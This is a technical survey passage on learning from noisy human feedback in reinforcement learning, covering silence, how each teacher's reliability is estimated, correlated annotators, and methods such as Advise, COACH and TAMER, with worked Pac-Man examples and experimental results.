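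*MILE* (2025) models a supervisor who steps in only if their own action would be considerably better than what they expect the robot to do. Silence then partly reflects the supervisor's expectations, and they will also stay silent when the robot is about to do something foolish that they didn't expect.

With chatbots, the chance of a reaction also depends on the kind of answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that people often copy a useful fact but rarely copy a chat reply, even one they enjoyed. Suppose a user likes an answer with probability 0.7 and never copies answers they dislike. If they copy 80 percent of the factual answers they like, the absence of a copy lowers the probability that they liked the answer to 0.32. If they copy only 5 percent of the chat replies they like, the probability falls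 only to 0.69.

Wang and colleagues train one network to predict whether the user likes an answer and another to predict whether the user would react to it. Like I-SABL, their method alternates between estimating the hidden causes of silence and updating its predictions. They tested it on three sets of rated answers, hiding most of the ratings to imitate silent users. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction of the ratings, the method scored 0.79, 0.52 and 0.31, compared with 0.55, 0.15 and 0.12 for treating every silence as dislike.

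It is less clear how well this would work on real logs. If users copy 7 percent of a certain kind of answer, they may like 70 percent and copy 10 percent of those, or like 10 percent and copy 70 percent of those. The copies alone fit both explanations equally well. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the estimated probabilities of liking and reacting are correct. This ambiguity is less of a problem for I-SABL, because its teachers can also press "bad" and it assumes that their strategy is the same in every situation.

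## Estimating how reliable each teacher is

Advise needs a value for C, and I-SABL needs the error rate, which is 1 − C. An agent can estimate C while it learns, but not from the labels alone.

### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose a teacher labels ten of Pac-Man's moves many times each. Five moves get "good" 80 percent of the time, and the other five get "bad" 80 percent of the time. Two explanations fit these labels equally well. The more obvious one is that the moves with mostly good labels are right and C is 0.8. The other is that those moves are wrong, the other five are right, and C is 0.2. More labels from this teacher won't help, because both explanations predict the same labels.

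Adding teachers solves part of the problem, because their reliability can be worked out from how often they agree. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) shows how to do this with three people. It measures reliability as θ = 2C − 1, where C is the probability that a teacher is right, so θ is 1 for a perfect teacher, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. If two teachers make independent errors and agree on a share p of the actions, then 2p − 1 is the product of their θs.

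Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74 percent of actions, Ann and Dana on 66 percent, and Ben and Dana on 62 percent. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Ann's θ squared is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so her θ is 0.8 or −0.8, and her C is 0.9 or 0.1. The same calculation gives a C of 0.8 or 0.2 for Ben and 0.7 or 0.3 for Dana. It requires no answer key, but it does not show whether all three are usually right or all three are usually wrong, because they would agree equally often in either case.

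The most common way to settle this is to assume people are mostly right. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three versions of the assumption: every person has a C of at least 0.5, the average C is at least 0.5, or one particular person is known to have a C of at least 0.5.

Someone could also check a few of a teacher's labels against known answers. If C is either 0.8 or 0.2, the majority of five checked labels identifies the right value 94 percent of the time. If C is either 0.55 or 0.45, similar confidence takes about 270 checked labels, which is hardly worth the effort for a teacher that close to guessing.

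Knowing what fraction of actions are right can also help. If a quarter of the actions are right and the teacher labels all of them, a teacher with C = 0.8 calls 35 percent of actions good, while one with C = 0.2 calls 65 percent good. This works only if errors are symmetric, because a lenient teacher also calls many actions good.

In a game, the agent can also use the reward as evidence. If a teacher keeps praising moves that lose the game, C is probably below 0.5.

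### Estimating C and the right action together

In their 2021 extension of Advise, Yamagata and colleagues use the reward in this way. They estimate C and the right actions together with expectation maximisation, the method that I-SABL uses to interpret silence. For one teacher and one action in one state, it works as follows:

1. Set C to 0.5.
2. Calculate the probability P that the action is right, using the labels, the current C and the reward policy. The reward policy supplies the prior, meaning the probability before the agent considers the labels.
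3. Set C to the expected share of correct labels. If the action is right, the good labels are correct, and if it is wrong, the bad ones are. This gives C = (P × good labels + (1 − P) × bad labels) / all labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until C stops changing.

Suppose an action has six good labels and two bad ones, the prior is 0.6, and C is currently 0.7. The prior odds are 1.5, and the label balance of 4 multiplies them by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30. The new odds are about 44, so P is 0.98. The expected number of correct labels is 0.98 × 6 + 0.02 × 2, or about 5.9 out of 8, so C rises to 0.74. Further rounds barely change C, since it can't exceed 0.75 when two of the eight labels disagree with the other six.

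The result depends heavily on the prior. The table uses the same eight labels throughout.

| Prior that the action is right | Starting C | C after one round | Final C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

With an even prior and a starting C of 0.5, the estimate never changes. At C = 0.5 the labels don't affect P, so P stays at 0.5. The expected number of correct labels is then half of six plus half of two, which is four out of eight, so C is 0.5 again. A prior slightly above or below 0.5 breaks the tie, but it also determines the answer, because the same teacher looks fairly reliable with a prior of 0.6 and mostly wrong with a prior of 0.4.

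The last row shows a practical problem. At the start of training, an agent with four moves has no reason to prefer any of them, so each has a prior probability of 0.25 of being right. If the teacher mostly praises a move that is right, the procedure estimates that the teacher is usually wrong, because under that prior any given move is probably wrong.

Yamagata and colleagues limit the damage by weighting the estimates from different state-action pairs when they combine them into a single C. Each time the agent takes an action, it adds that pair's estimate to a running average, weighted by the number of labels in that state multiplied by the sum of the absolute Q-values there. Q-values start at zero, so states where the agent has learned nothing from reward have no weight. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the Q-values start at or near zero. The sum is also a rough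 measure of knowledge, because a state next to a 500-point win can have large Q-values after very few visits.

In an earlier version of the method, the estimate of a teacher's consistency also depended on the agent's progress. Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback*, trained an agent to save power on a wrist sensor that recognises activities such as walking and sitting. The teachers were two programs, one using cameras in the room and the other using motion detectors. The estimated consistency of both rose during training as their labels came to match what the agent had learned. A low estimate early in training may therefore be due more to the agent's inexperience than to the teacher's inconsistency.

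### Eight teachers in Pac-Man

To combine several teachers, the agent keeps a separate label balance for each and multiplies their evidence. An action's weight in the feedback policy is the product, over all teachers n, of

(Cₙ/(1 − Cₙ))^Δₙ.

On a logarithmic scale, each label is a vote with weight ln(C/(1 − C)), where C is the probability that the teacher's label is correct. A "good" has a weight of 2.2 if the teacher has C = 0.9, 0.4 if C = 0.6, and 0 if the teacher is guessing (C = 0.5). A teacher with C = 0.2 has a weight of −1.4, so their "good" counts against the action. Bonald and Combes prove that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer mistakes if the values of C are known, the errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

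In the 2021 experiment, Yamagata and colleagues used the five-by-five Pac-Man board and eight simulated teachers with C evenly spaced from 0.2 to 0.9. Each teacher labelled 20 percent of steps. Averaged over 200 training runs of 2,000 games each, the estimates of C converged to the true values for all eight. The agent that estimated C learned faster than both an agent without labels and one that assumed C = 0.8 for every teacher.

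Assuming 0.8 for everybody wastes a lot of information. Suppose each of the eight teachers labels the same move once, and the move is equally likely to be good or bad. If every vote counts the same and a coin toss decides ties, the result is right 62 percent of the time. With the correct weights it is right 94 percent of the time, which is better than the best teacher alone. Most of the loss comes from the three teachers with C below 0.5, whose votes cancel those of the good teachers when all votes count the same.

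Yamagata and colleagues also trained the agent with one teacher at a time. When the agent estimated C, it learned about equally fast from a teacher with C = 0.2 and one with C = 0.8, and it did better the further C was from 0.5.

Few people are consistently wrong about a task they understand, so a teacher who seems to be may have swapped the two keys or may want to sabotage the agent. A more worrying possibility is that the teacher is right and the reward is wrong. Suppose a programmer gives a cleaning robot points for speed but forgets to penalise breakages. A teacher who labels careless moves bad will keep contradicting the reward, so the estimated C will fall. If it falls below 0.5, the robot will treat each "bad" as a reason to repeat the move. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that whoever runs the system should respond to a low estimate by checking both the teacher and the reward. This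 is sensible, but it requires someone to look at the estimate before the agent acts on it.

### Following a teacher who changes

A running average that gives every estimate the same weight changes more slowly as estimates accumulate. The thousandth estimate moves the average by only a thousandth of its difference from the previous average. A reliable teacher who becomes careless after a thousand estimates would therefore keep a high average for a long time.

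Yamagata and colleagues therefore include a forgetting factor, ζ, which they set to 0.98. If a new estimate has weight w and all earlier ones together have weight W, the average moves a fraction w/(w + W) of the way towards the new estimate. The agent then replaces W with w + ζW. With equal weights, W levels off at 50w instead of growing forever, and from then on each new estimate moves the average 1/51 of the way towards it.

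Suppose a teacher's C drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and each new estimate reflects the drop immediately. With forgetting, the average falls halfway, to 0.75, after about 35 updates. Without forgetting, an average of 1,000 earlier estimates would need another 1,000 to fall that far. The drawback of forgetting is that the average never settles completely, because it depends mostly on the last hundred or so estimates.

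The new estimates won't reflect the drop immediately. The forgetting factor discounts old estimates of C, but the agent calculates each new estimate from all the labels the teacher has given on that action. If an action has 40 old labels and two new ones, the estimate still mainly reflects the teacher's past behaviour. The simulated teachers never changed, so the experiments don't show how well the method would track a teacher who changes.

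### Starting with a prior and choosing what to ask

In their 2025 version, Erskine and colleagues replace the single estimate of C with a probability distribution over its values. They use variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by splitting it into simpler ones and updating them in turn, in this case the agent's beliefs about which actions are right and its beliefs about each teacher's C. Unlike the 2021 method, the 2025 version pools all of a teacher's labels before estimating C, and the labels of all the teachers help to determine which actions are right.

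The distribution for each teacher starts as if the agent had already seen 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, so the agent assumes from the start that teachers are mostly right. This also stops a few labels from having too much influence. After six labels that agree with the agent's beliefs and two that don't, the teacher's estimated reliability falls only from 0.90 to 0.89.

The same caution is a drawback with a poor teacher. In the Pac-Man experiments with several teachers, the four teachers had C values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, so the prior was right for only one of them. Even if the agent knew which actions were right, it would need about 200 labels from the teacher with C = 0.3 to lower its estimate to 0.5. Until then, it would treat that teacher's labels as more likely right than wrong, when they are more likely wrong.

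Erskine and colleagues also let the agent choose which of its actions the teachers should label. After a game, it calculates the probability p that each action it took was the best one available, and asks about those where it is least certain. The usual measure of uncertainty, entropy, is highest at p = 0.5. But with four moves, an agent that knows nothing gives each a probability of 0.25, so a p of 0.5 already means it has learned something. They therefore first rescale p to

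p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1)),

where N is the number of moves, and take the entropy of p′. With four moves, the resulting score is 1 at p = 0.25, 0.81 at p = 0.5 and 0.22 at p = 0.9.

They tested this in Pac-Man and two other grid games. In Taxi, the agent drives a passenger to a destination, and in Frozen Lake, it crosses the ice without falling into a hole. They also used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some preclinical trials. The agent chose insulin doses for three virtual patients, with five simulated teachers whose C ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. For the games, the table shows the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the agent learns faster. For the patients, it shows the percentage of training time that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range.

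| Task | No labels | Labels on randomly chosen actions | Labels on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, easy gates | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, medium gates | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen Lake, hard gates | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Glucose, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
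| Glucose, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Glucose, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having labels at all. In Pac-Man, randomly chosen labels added 85 points, and choosing them carefully added another 29. For the adult patient, the gains were 20 and 8 percentage points.

In Taxi, choosing which actions to ask about made almost no difference. Erskine and colleagues suspect that this is because many routes work there, so the agent can be uncertain between several equally good moves, and a label on one of them helps little. They built the four Frozen Lake maps to test this idea. One is open and has several routes, while the other three make the agent pass through increasingly awkward gates. Asking about uncertain actions beat random labels by 38 percent on the hardest map and 12 percent on the medium one, which fits their explanation. The open map fits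 less well, because the gain there was 6 percent, compared with less than 1 percent on the easy gated map.

In Pac-Man, estimating C avoided the poor results that Erskine and colleagues saw when the agent wrongly assumed C was 0.8. But when 0.8 was the true value, an agent that was given it did better than one that had to estimate it. It therefore makes sense to use a measurement of the teacher's consistency if there is one, and estimation is most useful when there isn't.

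All these teachers were programs with a constant C and independent errors. The glucose results also come from only three virtual patients, with five training runs each, so they are weak evidence of how the method would work with doctors.

### From doctors to crowds

The idea of estimating people's error rates without an answer key comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) uses expectation maximisation to estimate how often individual clinicians make mistakes in patient records when the patient's true answer isn't available. They called the method "slow but sure".

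Their model gives each person a separate error rate for each possible true answer. For good and bad labels, that means an α and a β for every teacher instead of a single C. With no reward to supply a prior, the usual procedure starts from the majority vote, measures how often each person agrees with it, gives more weight to those who agree more often, and repeats. Starting from the majority also amounts to assuming that most people are right.

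Estimating the extra rate can help recover the true labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares the methods on simulated annotators. When no annotators were adversarial, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more of the true labels than a majority vote. When two of twelve annotators were adversarial and error rates depended on the true answer, it recovered 8.7 to 10.8 points more.

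In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) added a classifier that learns to predict the right answer from features of the case, such as the shape of a spot on an X-ray. The classifier's prediction then serves as the prior for the next round, much as the reward policy does for Yamagata and colleagues. They tested this with simulated radiologists on 2,115 suspicious regions in mammograms, for which biopsies had shown whether there was cancer.

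With two experts and three novices, the chance that a cancerous region scored higher than a harmless one was 0.991 with the method and 0.962 with a majority vote. With one expert and seven novices, the figures were 0.967 and 0.872. The difference nearly disappeared on 75 breast scans labelled by four real radiologists, at 0.944 and 0.937. The classifier trained on those real labels improved more, from 0.828 with a majority vote to 0.879 with the method.

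*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to data for training language models. It estimates the reliability of 227 annotators who compared pairs of answers. The average was 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect and picking at random among "first", "second" and "tie" gives 0.33. Some annotators scored below 0.4, mostly because they had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. A prior like Erskine's would keep their estimates near the average until they had given more labels.

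### Teachers who share a mistake

These methods depend on teachers making independent errors. When two people are wrong about the same things, their agreement looks like reliability.

Suppose Ann and Ben learned Pac-Man from the same bad guide. They always give the same labels, which are right 70 percent of the time. Dana learned the game by herself and is right 90 percent of the time. Ann and Ben each agree with Dana on 66 percent of actions. Bonald and Combes' formula then gives Ann and Ben a C of 1 and Dana a C of 0.66. The agent would treat all of Ann and Ben's labels as correct and ignore Dana's, even though she is the best teacher of the three.

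Even partial overlap distorts the estimates. With independent errors, Ann and Ben would agree on 58 percent of actions. If they agree on 80 percent, the formula gives each of them 0.89 and Dana 0.71. Torrance (1994) described the same pattern in medical testing, where the usual methods underestimate the error rates of dependent observers and overestimate those of independent ones.

Raykar and colleagues introduce their method with the example of one expert outvoted by novices who all give the same wrong answer. But their simulated novices made independent mistakes, so the mammogram results don't show that the method would recover the expert's answer in that case. They acknowledge in a footnote that real radiologists' labels are correlated, for instance because almost all of them recognise an advanced cancer.

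Adding more teachers doesn't necessarily help. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that a method that assumes judges are independent can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong however many judges are added, even if each judge is right more often than not. Their method also estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and lets this differ depending on the true answer. With six language models as judges, it was right 90 percent of the time on whether a text answered a question, compared with 82 percent for a weighted vote that assumed independence. On toxic comments the figures were 79 and 72 percent, and on summaries 68 and 61 percent. Estimating how every pair votes together takes a lot of data, though. The experiments used 1,000 to 3,000 items labelled by all six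 judges, far more than most groups of human teachers would provide.

In a game, reward offers some protection against mistakes that teachers share. The 2021 method estimates each teacher's C from that teacher's labels and the reward policy, so Ann doesn't gain credibility by agreeing with Ben. However, the agent multiplies their evidence as if it were independent, so it counts their shared mistake twice. And if both label a good move bad early in training, the agent may try it too rarely to learn from the reward that they were wrong.

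Teachers who want different things create a similar problem. If most of them like the short route past the ghost and the rest don't, a method that looks for one right answer will tend to rate the majority as reliable and the minority as usually wrong. If the minority's C is below 0.5, their labels count as evidence for the route they dislike. Leaving people out also affects the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent annotators from data used to train language models changed the majority's verdict on what was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

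## Labels that change as the agent learns

Estimating a teacher's reliability requires a fixed right answer for each action, but a careful teacher may label the same action differently as the agent learns. A teacher who judges Pac-Man's progress may call the detour good while Pac-Man still usually runs into the ghost, and bad later, when it should be going straight to the pellet.

### One step, three histories

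MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people label this way. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants learned beforehand that the dog had already been trained to one of these levels, and they saw an example of each.

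Every participant then watched three walks from the same starting square. One group first saw two bad walks, another two alright walks and a third two good ones. The last walk was alright for all three groups, whatever feedback the participant had given. Everyone therefore rated the same first step of that walk, with only the dog's earlier walks differing between groups.

The ratings came from a slider that ran from −50 to 50, with marks for scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats, and "do nothing" at zero.

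| First two walks | Mean rating of the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The first group's ratings differed significantly from those of each of the other groups. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people were in each group. Tiredness can't easily explain the result, because everyone had watched two walks by then.

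With two buttons, most of the first group would presumably have pressed "good" and most of the others "bad". But even the first group was divided. Half of its ratings were 24 or higher, yet its mean was only 9.8, so the other half must have averaged about −4 or less.

The results fit the broad idea that labels depend on the agent's history better than they fit the narrower idea that labels measure the advantage. If a dog always takes a certain step, the advantage of that step is zero, because it is no better or worse than what the dog usually does. If people rated by advantage, those who had seen two alright walks should have left the slider near the middle. Instead they gave the lowest ratings, though not significantly lower than people who had seen good walks. They may have been comparing the dog both with its past behaviour and with what they wanted from it.

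### Fewer labels as training goes on

If teachers comment on progress, they should also say less as the agent improves. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, that action's advantage is close to zero, so there is little left to praise. MacGlashan and colleagues note that animal trainers learn to deliberately reduce their praise for a good habit as the animal adopts it.

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes an early example, a program called Cobot in the text-based online world LambdaMOO. Users could reward or punish Cobot for actions such as suggesting a topic or starting a word game. Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of the 254 gave 20 or fewer rewards and punishments.

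Cobot learned what its most active trainers wanted, even though its average reward fell during the experiment, which would normally mean that the agent was getting worse. One user, who gave feedback 594 times, liked "roll calls", a game in which people sign up to a shared sentiment. Cobot's policy for this user chose roll calls 99 percent of the time. The user still gave feedback less and less often, as did another active trainer whose preferences Cobot had learned. Isbell and colleagues concluded that satisfied users stop rewarding correct actions and punishing occasional mistakes.

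They also thought that tastes changed, because LambdaMOO's users valued novelty and tired of features they had once enjoyed. But some apparent changes of taste are stable preferences that depend on recent events. One user, for example, particularly disliked roll calls when there had just been several. Cobot could learn this as a stable preference because its description of the situation included recent roll calls. To an agent without that information, the user's taste would have seemed to change.

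Later work on training from human reward found the same decline. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, by Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, summarises earlier research as showing that people give plenty of feedback early in training and very little afterwards. The decline isn't universal. The people who taught Sophie to bake a cake gave more feedback over most of the session once they saw that it was working.

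Teachers might also say less because they are tired or bored. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students train a program to play Tetris. One version chose worse moves whenever the student's feedback became less frequent. Students gave this version more feedback, so at least some of the drop in feedback must come from having less to correct, or from paying less attention to a player who is doing well. It is less clear that the extra feedback helped the program learn. In a separate experiment, 27 students knew that the program was learning from them and 30 believed they were judging a recording. The two groups gave feedback about as often as each other, and the program learned about as well with either group.

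More engaged trainers don't always give better labels. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), Li, Whiteson and colleagues had 51 people train a Tetris program. Some saw a bar graph of the program's performance, others saw one of its uncertainty about its moves, and the rest saw neither. Both groups who saw a graph trained for longer and gave more feedback than those who didn't. The performance graph led to better play. The uncertainty graph produced the most feedback but worse play, possibly because people tried to shrink the bars without caring much which label they gave.

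None of this shows how quickly a tired teacher's error rate rises. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) advises designers to consider how fatigue affects the amount and quality of feedback. A drop in the number of labels can't be used to measure quality, because the teacher may simply be satisfied.

Silence can also change meaning as the agent improves. When a teacher who mostly rewards becomes satisfied, stops praising and only corrects mistakes, silence after a move becomes evidence that the move was right, not wrong. An agent that still uses its first estimate of the teacher's strategy will mistake this silence for disapproval and abandon moves it has learned correctly.

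Eventually the teacher may stop giving labels altogether. The simulated teachers in *DQN-TAMER* (2018) skip labels at random and stop before training ends, and earlier algorithms learned worse after the teachers stopped.

### What a fixed C makes of changing labels

Suppose Pac-Man takes the detour six times early in training and the teacher presses "good" each time. The agent has already ruled out running into the ghost, and the reward policy doesn't favour either the detour or the direct route, which has no labels. If the agent uses Advise with C = 0.8, its odds that the detour is the right move are now 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1.

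Later, the teacher wants the direct route and starts pressing "bad". After three of these labels, the agent still gives the detour a 98 percent probability of being right. After six, the label balance is zero and the agent rates the two routes equally likely to be right, as it did before the teacher gave any labels, even though all twelve labels were sensible.

Estimating C makes this worse. If an action has only one true label but receives six good labels and six bad ones, half of them must be wrong. Yamagata and colleagues' procedure would therefore estimate C at 0.5 from this action, and pooling that estimate with others would lower the agent's trust in the teacher everywhere.

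### COACH

COACH allows for this by treating each label as an estimate of the advantage of the action under the agent's current policy. It changes the policy directly instead of counting labels:

1. The agent chooses an action a in state s with probability π(s, a).
2. The teacher responds with a number f. With plain labels this is +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for silence.
3. The agent works out how to change its policy's parameters, θ, to make the action more likely. This direction is the gradient, ∇π(s, a).
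4. It changes the parameters by η × f × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a), where η sets the step size. A positive f makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for how often the agent takes each action. Without it, a common action would have more influence than a rare one simply because the teacher has more chances to respond to it.

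In a simple version, the agent keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which makes each probability proportional to e^score. If the chosen action has probability π, a "good" raises its score by η(1 − π) and lowers each other action's score by η times its own probability. The table shows the effect on Pac-Man with η = 1, starting from a policy that usually runs into the ghost.

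| Labels so far | Left, into the ghost | Up, the detour | Right, straight to the pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 good on up | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 6 good on up | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 6 good on up, then 1 good on right | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 6 good on up, then 6 bad on up | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The last row shows that opposite labels can largely cancel in COACH too. Criticising the detour makes Pac-Man more likely to do something else, which can include running into the ghost again. COACH avoids this only if the teacher keeps responding as Pac-Man changes, pressing "bad" when it goes left and "good" when it tries the direct route. One "good" for the direct route helps much more here than one "bad" for the detour, which would raise the probability of going right by less than one percentage point.

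Part of the problem is that the two buttons don't record the size of the advantage, so +12 and +992 both become "good". Once Pac-Man nearly always takes the detour, the Q-values from the earlier example give advantages of about −992 for going left into the ghost, 0 for the detour and +12 for the direct route. A teacher who reported these numbers would strongly criticize going left, mildly praise the direct route and hardly comment on the detour.

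### When COACH converges

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change can improve. They assume that the agent visits states and draws actions according to its current policy. They also assume that the average label for an action equals its Q-value under that policy minus an amount that is the same for every action in the state. The advantage meets this condition because it is the Q-value minus V(s).

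Since only the average matters, COACH can tolerate some random errors. If the teacher means to report the advantage but reverses its sign with probability ε, the average label is (1 − 2ε) times the advantage. At C = 0.8 (ε = 0.2), the agent still moves in the right direction on average, at 60 percent of the speed. COACH has no mechanism for detecting wrong labels, but a later variant, CANDERE-COACH, has one.

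A teacher who praises every action equally doesn't push the policy in any direction on average. But each "good" still strengthens whatever action the agent just took, so the habits it forms can depend on chance.

The condition on the average label also requires the teacher to know the agent's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that this would strictly require looking inside the agent, and that in practice people estimate the policy by watching the agent act. A teacher who hasn't noticed that Pac-Man now avoids the ghost will keep praising the detour, so COACH will keep reinforcing it.

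### COACH compared with a fixed target

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with ordinary Q-learning and with TAMER, an earlier method by Knox and Stone. TAMER learns to predict the teacher's feedback for each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent had to cross an eight-by-five grid while avoiding a row of bad cells. A program gave three kinds of feedback, and the researchers ran each combination of method and feedback 99 times.

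- With ordinary task rewards, Q-learning did best. TAMER could fail to learn, and COACH did poorly unless each reward also affected earlier actions.
- With praise for every correct action, whatever the agent's policy, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Q-learning did badly because it could collect praise by going round in circles.
- With the exact advantage as feedback, COACH did best. TAMER never improved in 29 percent of runs, and Q-learning was still failing after 100 attempts at the task in 14 percent.

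COACH's win in the third condition is unsurprising, since the program gave it exactly the feedback it assumes. Its result in the second condition is more encouraging, because it still did well with a teacher whose standards never changed. The comparison didn't include Advise or SABL.

The researchers also trained a wheeled robot to perform five behaviours, such as following a ball or moving back and forth between two objects. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so the result doesn't show how well COACH would do with ordinary users.

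The robot experiment also showed how fading praise can mislead a learner with a fixed target. The trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward, and it then drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large total reward for staying still, so the small reward lowered that estimate below its estimate for driving. In COACH, any positive label makes the action more likely.

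On the robot, COACH assigned each label to the decision made six steps earlier, to allow for the trainer's 0.2-second reaction time. It also spread the label over earlier decisions, using a running record called an eligibility trace. An ordinary label's influence halved about every 14 decisions, or roughly half a second. The trainer could also give a special +4 reward, whose influence took nearly four minutes to halve, so it reinforced almost everything the robot had done in the session.

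Reusing old labels brings the original problem back. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extends COACH to neural networks and stores past labels so that the agent can learn from each one several times. The method adjusts for changes in the policy by multiplying each stored action's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If Pac-Man took the detour with probability 0.4 when the teacher praised it and now takes it with probability 0.9, the old praise gets a weight of 2.25. This corrects for the change in the agent's behaviour but not for the change in the teacher's standard, so it gives more weight to praise the teacher may no longer give.

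### Forgetting, keeping the latest label and comparing

An agent that counts labels can instead give less weight to old ones, which Yamagata and colleagues' forgetting factor for C doesn't do.

The agent can discount older labels by assuming a fixed chance, h, that the teacher's view of an action has reversed since the previous label. Before using a new label, the agent replaces p, its probability that the action is good, with (1 − h)p + h(1 − p), then applies Bayes' rule as usual. If h is 0, all labels count equally, and if h is 0.5, only the latest label counts. The table shows the probability that the detour is good when C = 0.8.

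| Labels on the detour | All labels count equally (h = 0) | Old labels fade (h = 0.05) | Only the latest counts (h = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 good | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 6 good, 1 bad | 0.999 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 6 good, 2 bad | 0.996 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 6 good, 3 bad | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 6 good, 6 bad | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

If the first "bad" is a mistake, an agent that keeps only the latest label immediately treats a good move as bad, while one with h = 0.05 still prefers it. If the teacher's view has changed, the agent with h = 0.05 changes its preference after two labels.

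Keeping only the latest label makes sense when labels are almost never wrong. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a user's preferences change at most K times, an agent that corrects itself after its first mistake following each change makes a number of mistakes at most proportional to K, however long it runs. If the agent never uses feedback on its actions, its mistakes grow in proportion to the length of the run. The proof assumes that feedback on a mistake reveals the right action. A correct "bad" label does this when there are two actions, but with four it leaves three possibilities.

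Forgetting is less suitable when the teacher is commenting on progress. Suppose Pac-Man ran into the ghost three times on Monday and got a "bad" each time. With h = 0.05, the probability that running into the ghost is good is 0.03, slightly higher than the 0.02 for the detour after all twelve labels. The agent may still find the direct route by elimination, but its estimates no longer rank the detour above running into the ghost.

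Comparing labels given close together preserves the teacher's ranking of behaviors, even when labels given at different times contradict each other. For example, a teacher might call running into the ghost bad and the detour good on Monday, then call the detour bad and the direct route good on Friday. Comparing the labels within each day gives a consistent ranking, with the direct route first, the detour second and running into the ghost last.

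*Pref-GUIDE* applies this idea to numerical feedback. It suggests that people may reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to go straight for the goal. It therefore compares only moments within the same five-second window and counts small differences in rating as ties. Each window contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. Removing the window made the trained agents perform worse. The method beat direct prediction of the ratings in all three games with feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, but did slightly worse in the treasure hunt with feedback from all 50 people.

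Good/bad labels would give such a method less information, because two "good" labels don't show which action was better. For example, a window with seven good labels and three bad ones has 21 informative pairs, while a window with ten good labels has none. Comparing labels from different situations can also be misleading, since a move may look worse than the previous one only because the agent had no better option.

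| What causes the labels to change | Suitable approach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | Count all labels equally | Slow to notice a real change |
| Occasional changes in what the teacher wants, plus slips | Give old labels less weight | Never becomes fully certain |
| Changes in what the teacher wants, with almost no slips | Keep the latest label | One slip reverses the verdict |
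| The agent's own progress | COACH | Needs a teacher who follows the current policy and keeps responding |
| A standard that rises or falls for all actions alike | Compare labels given close together | Needs both good and bad labels in the same window |

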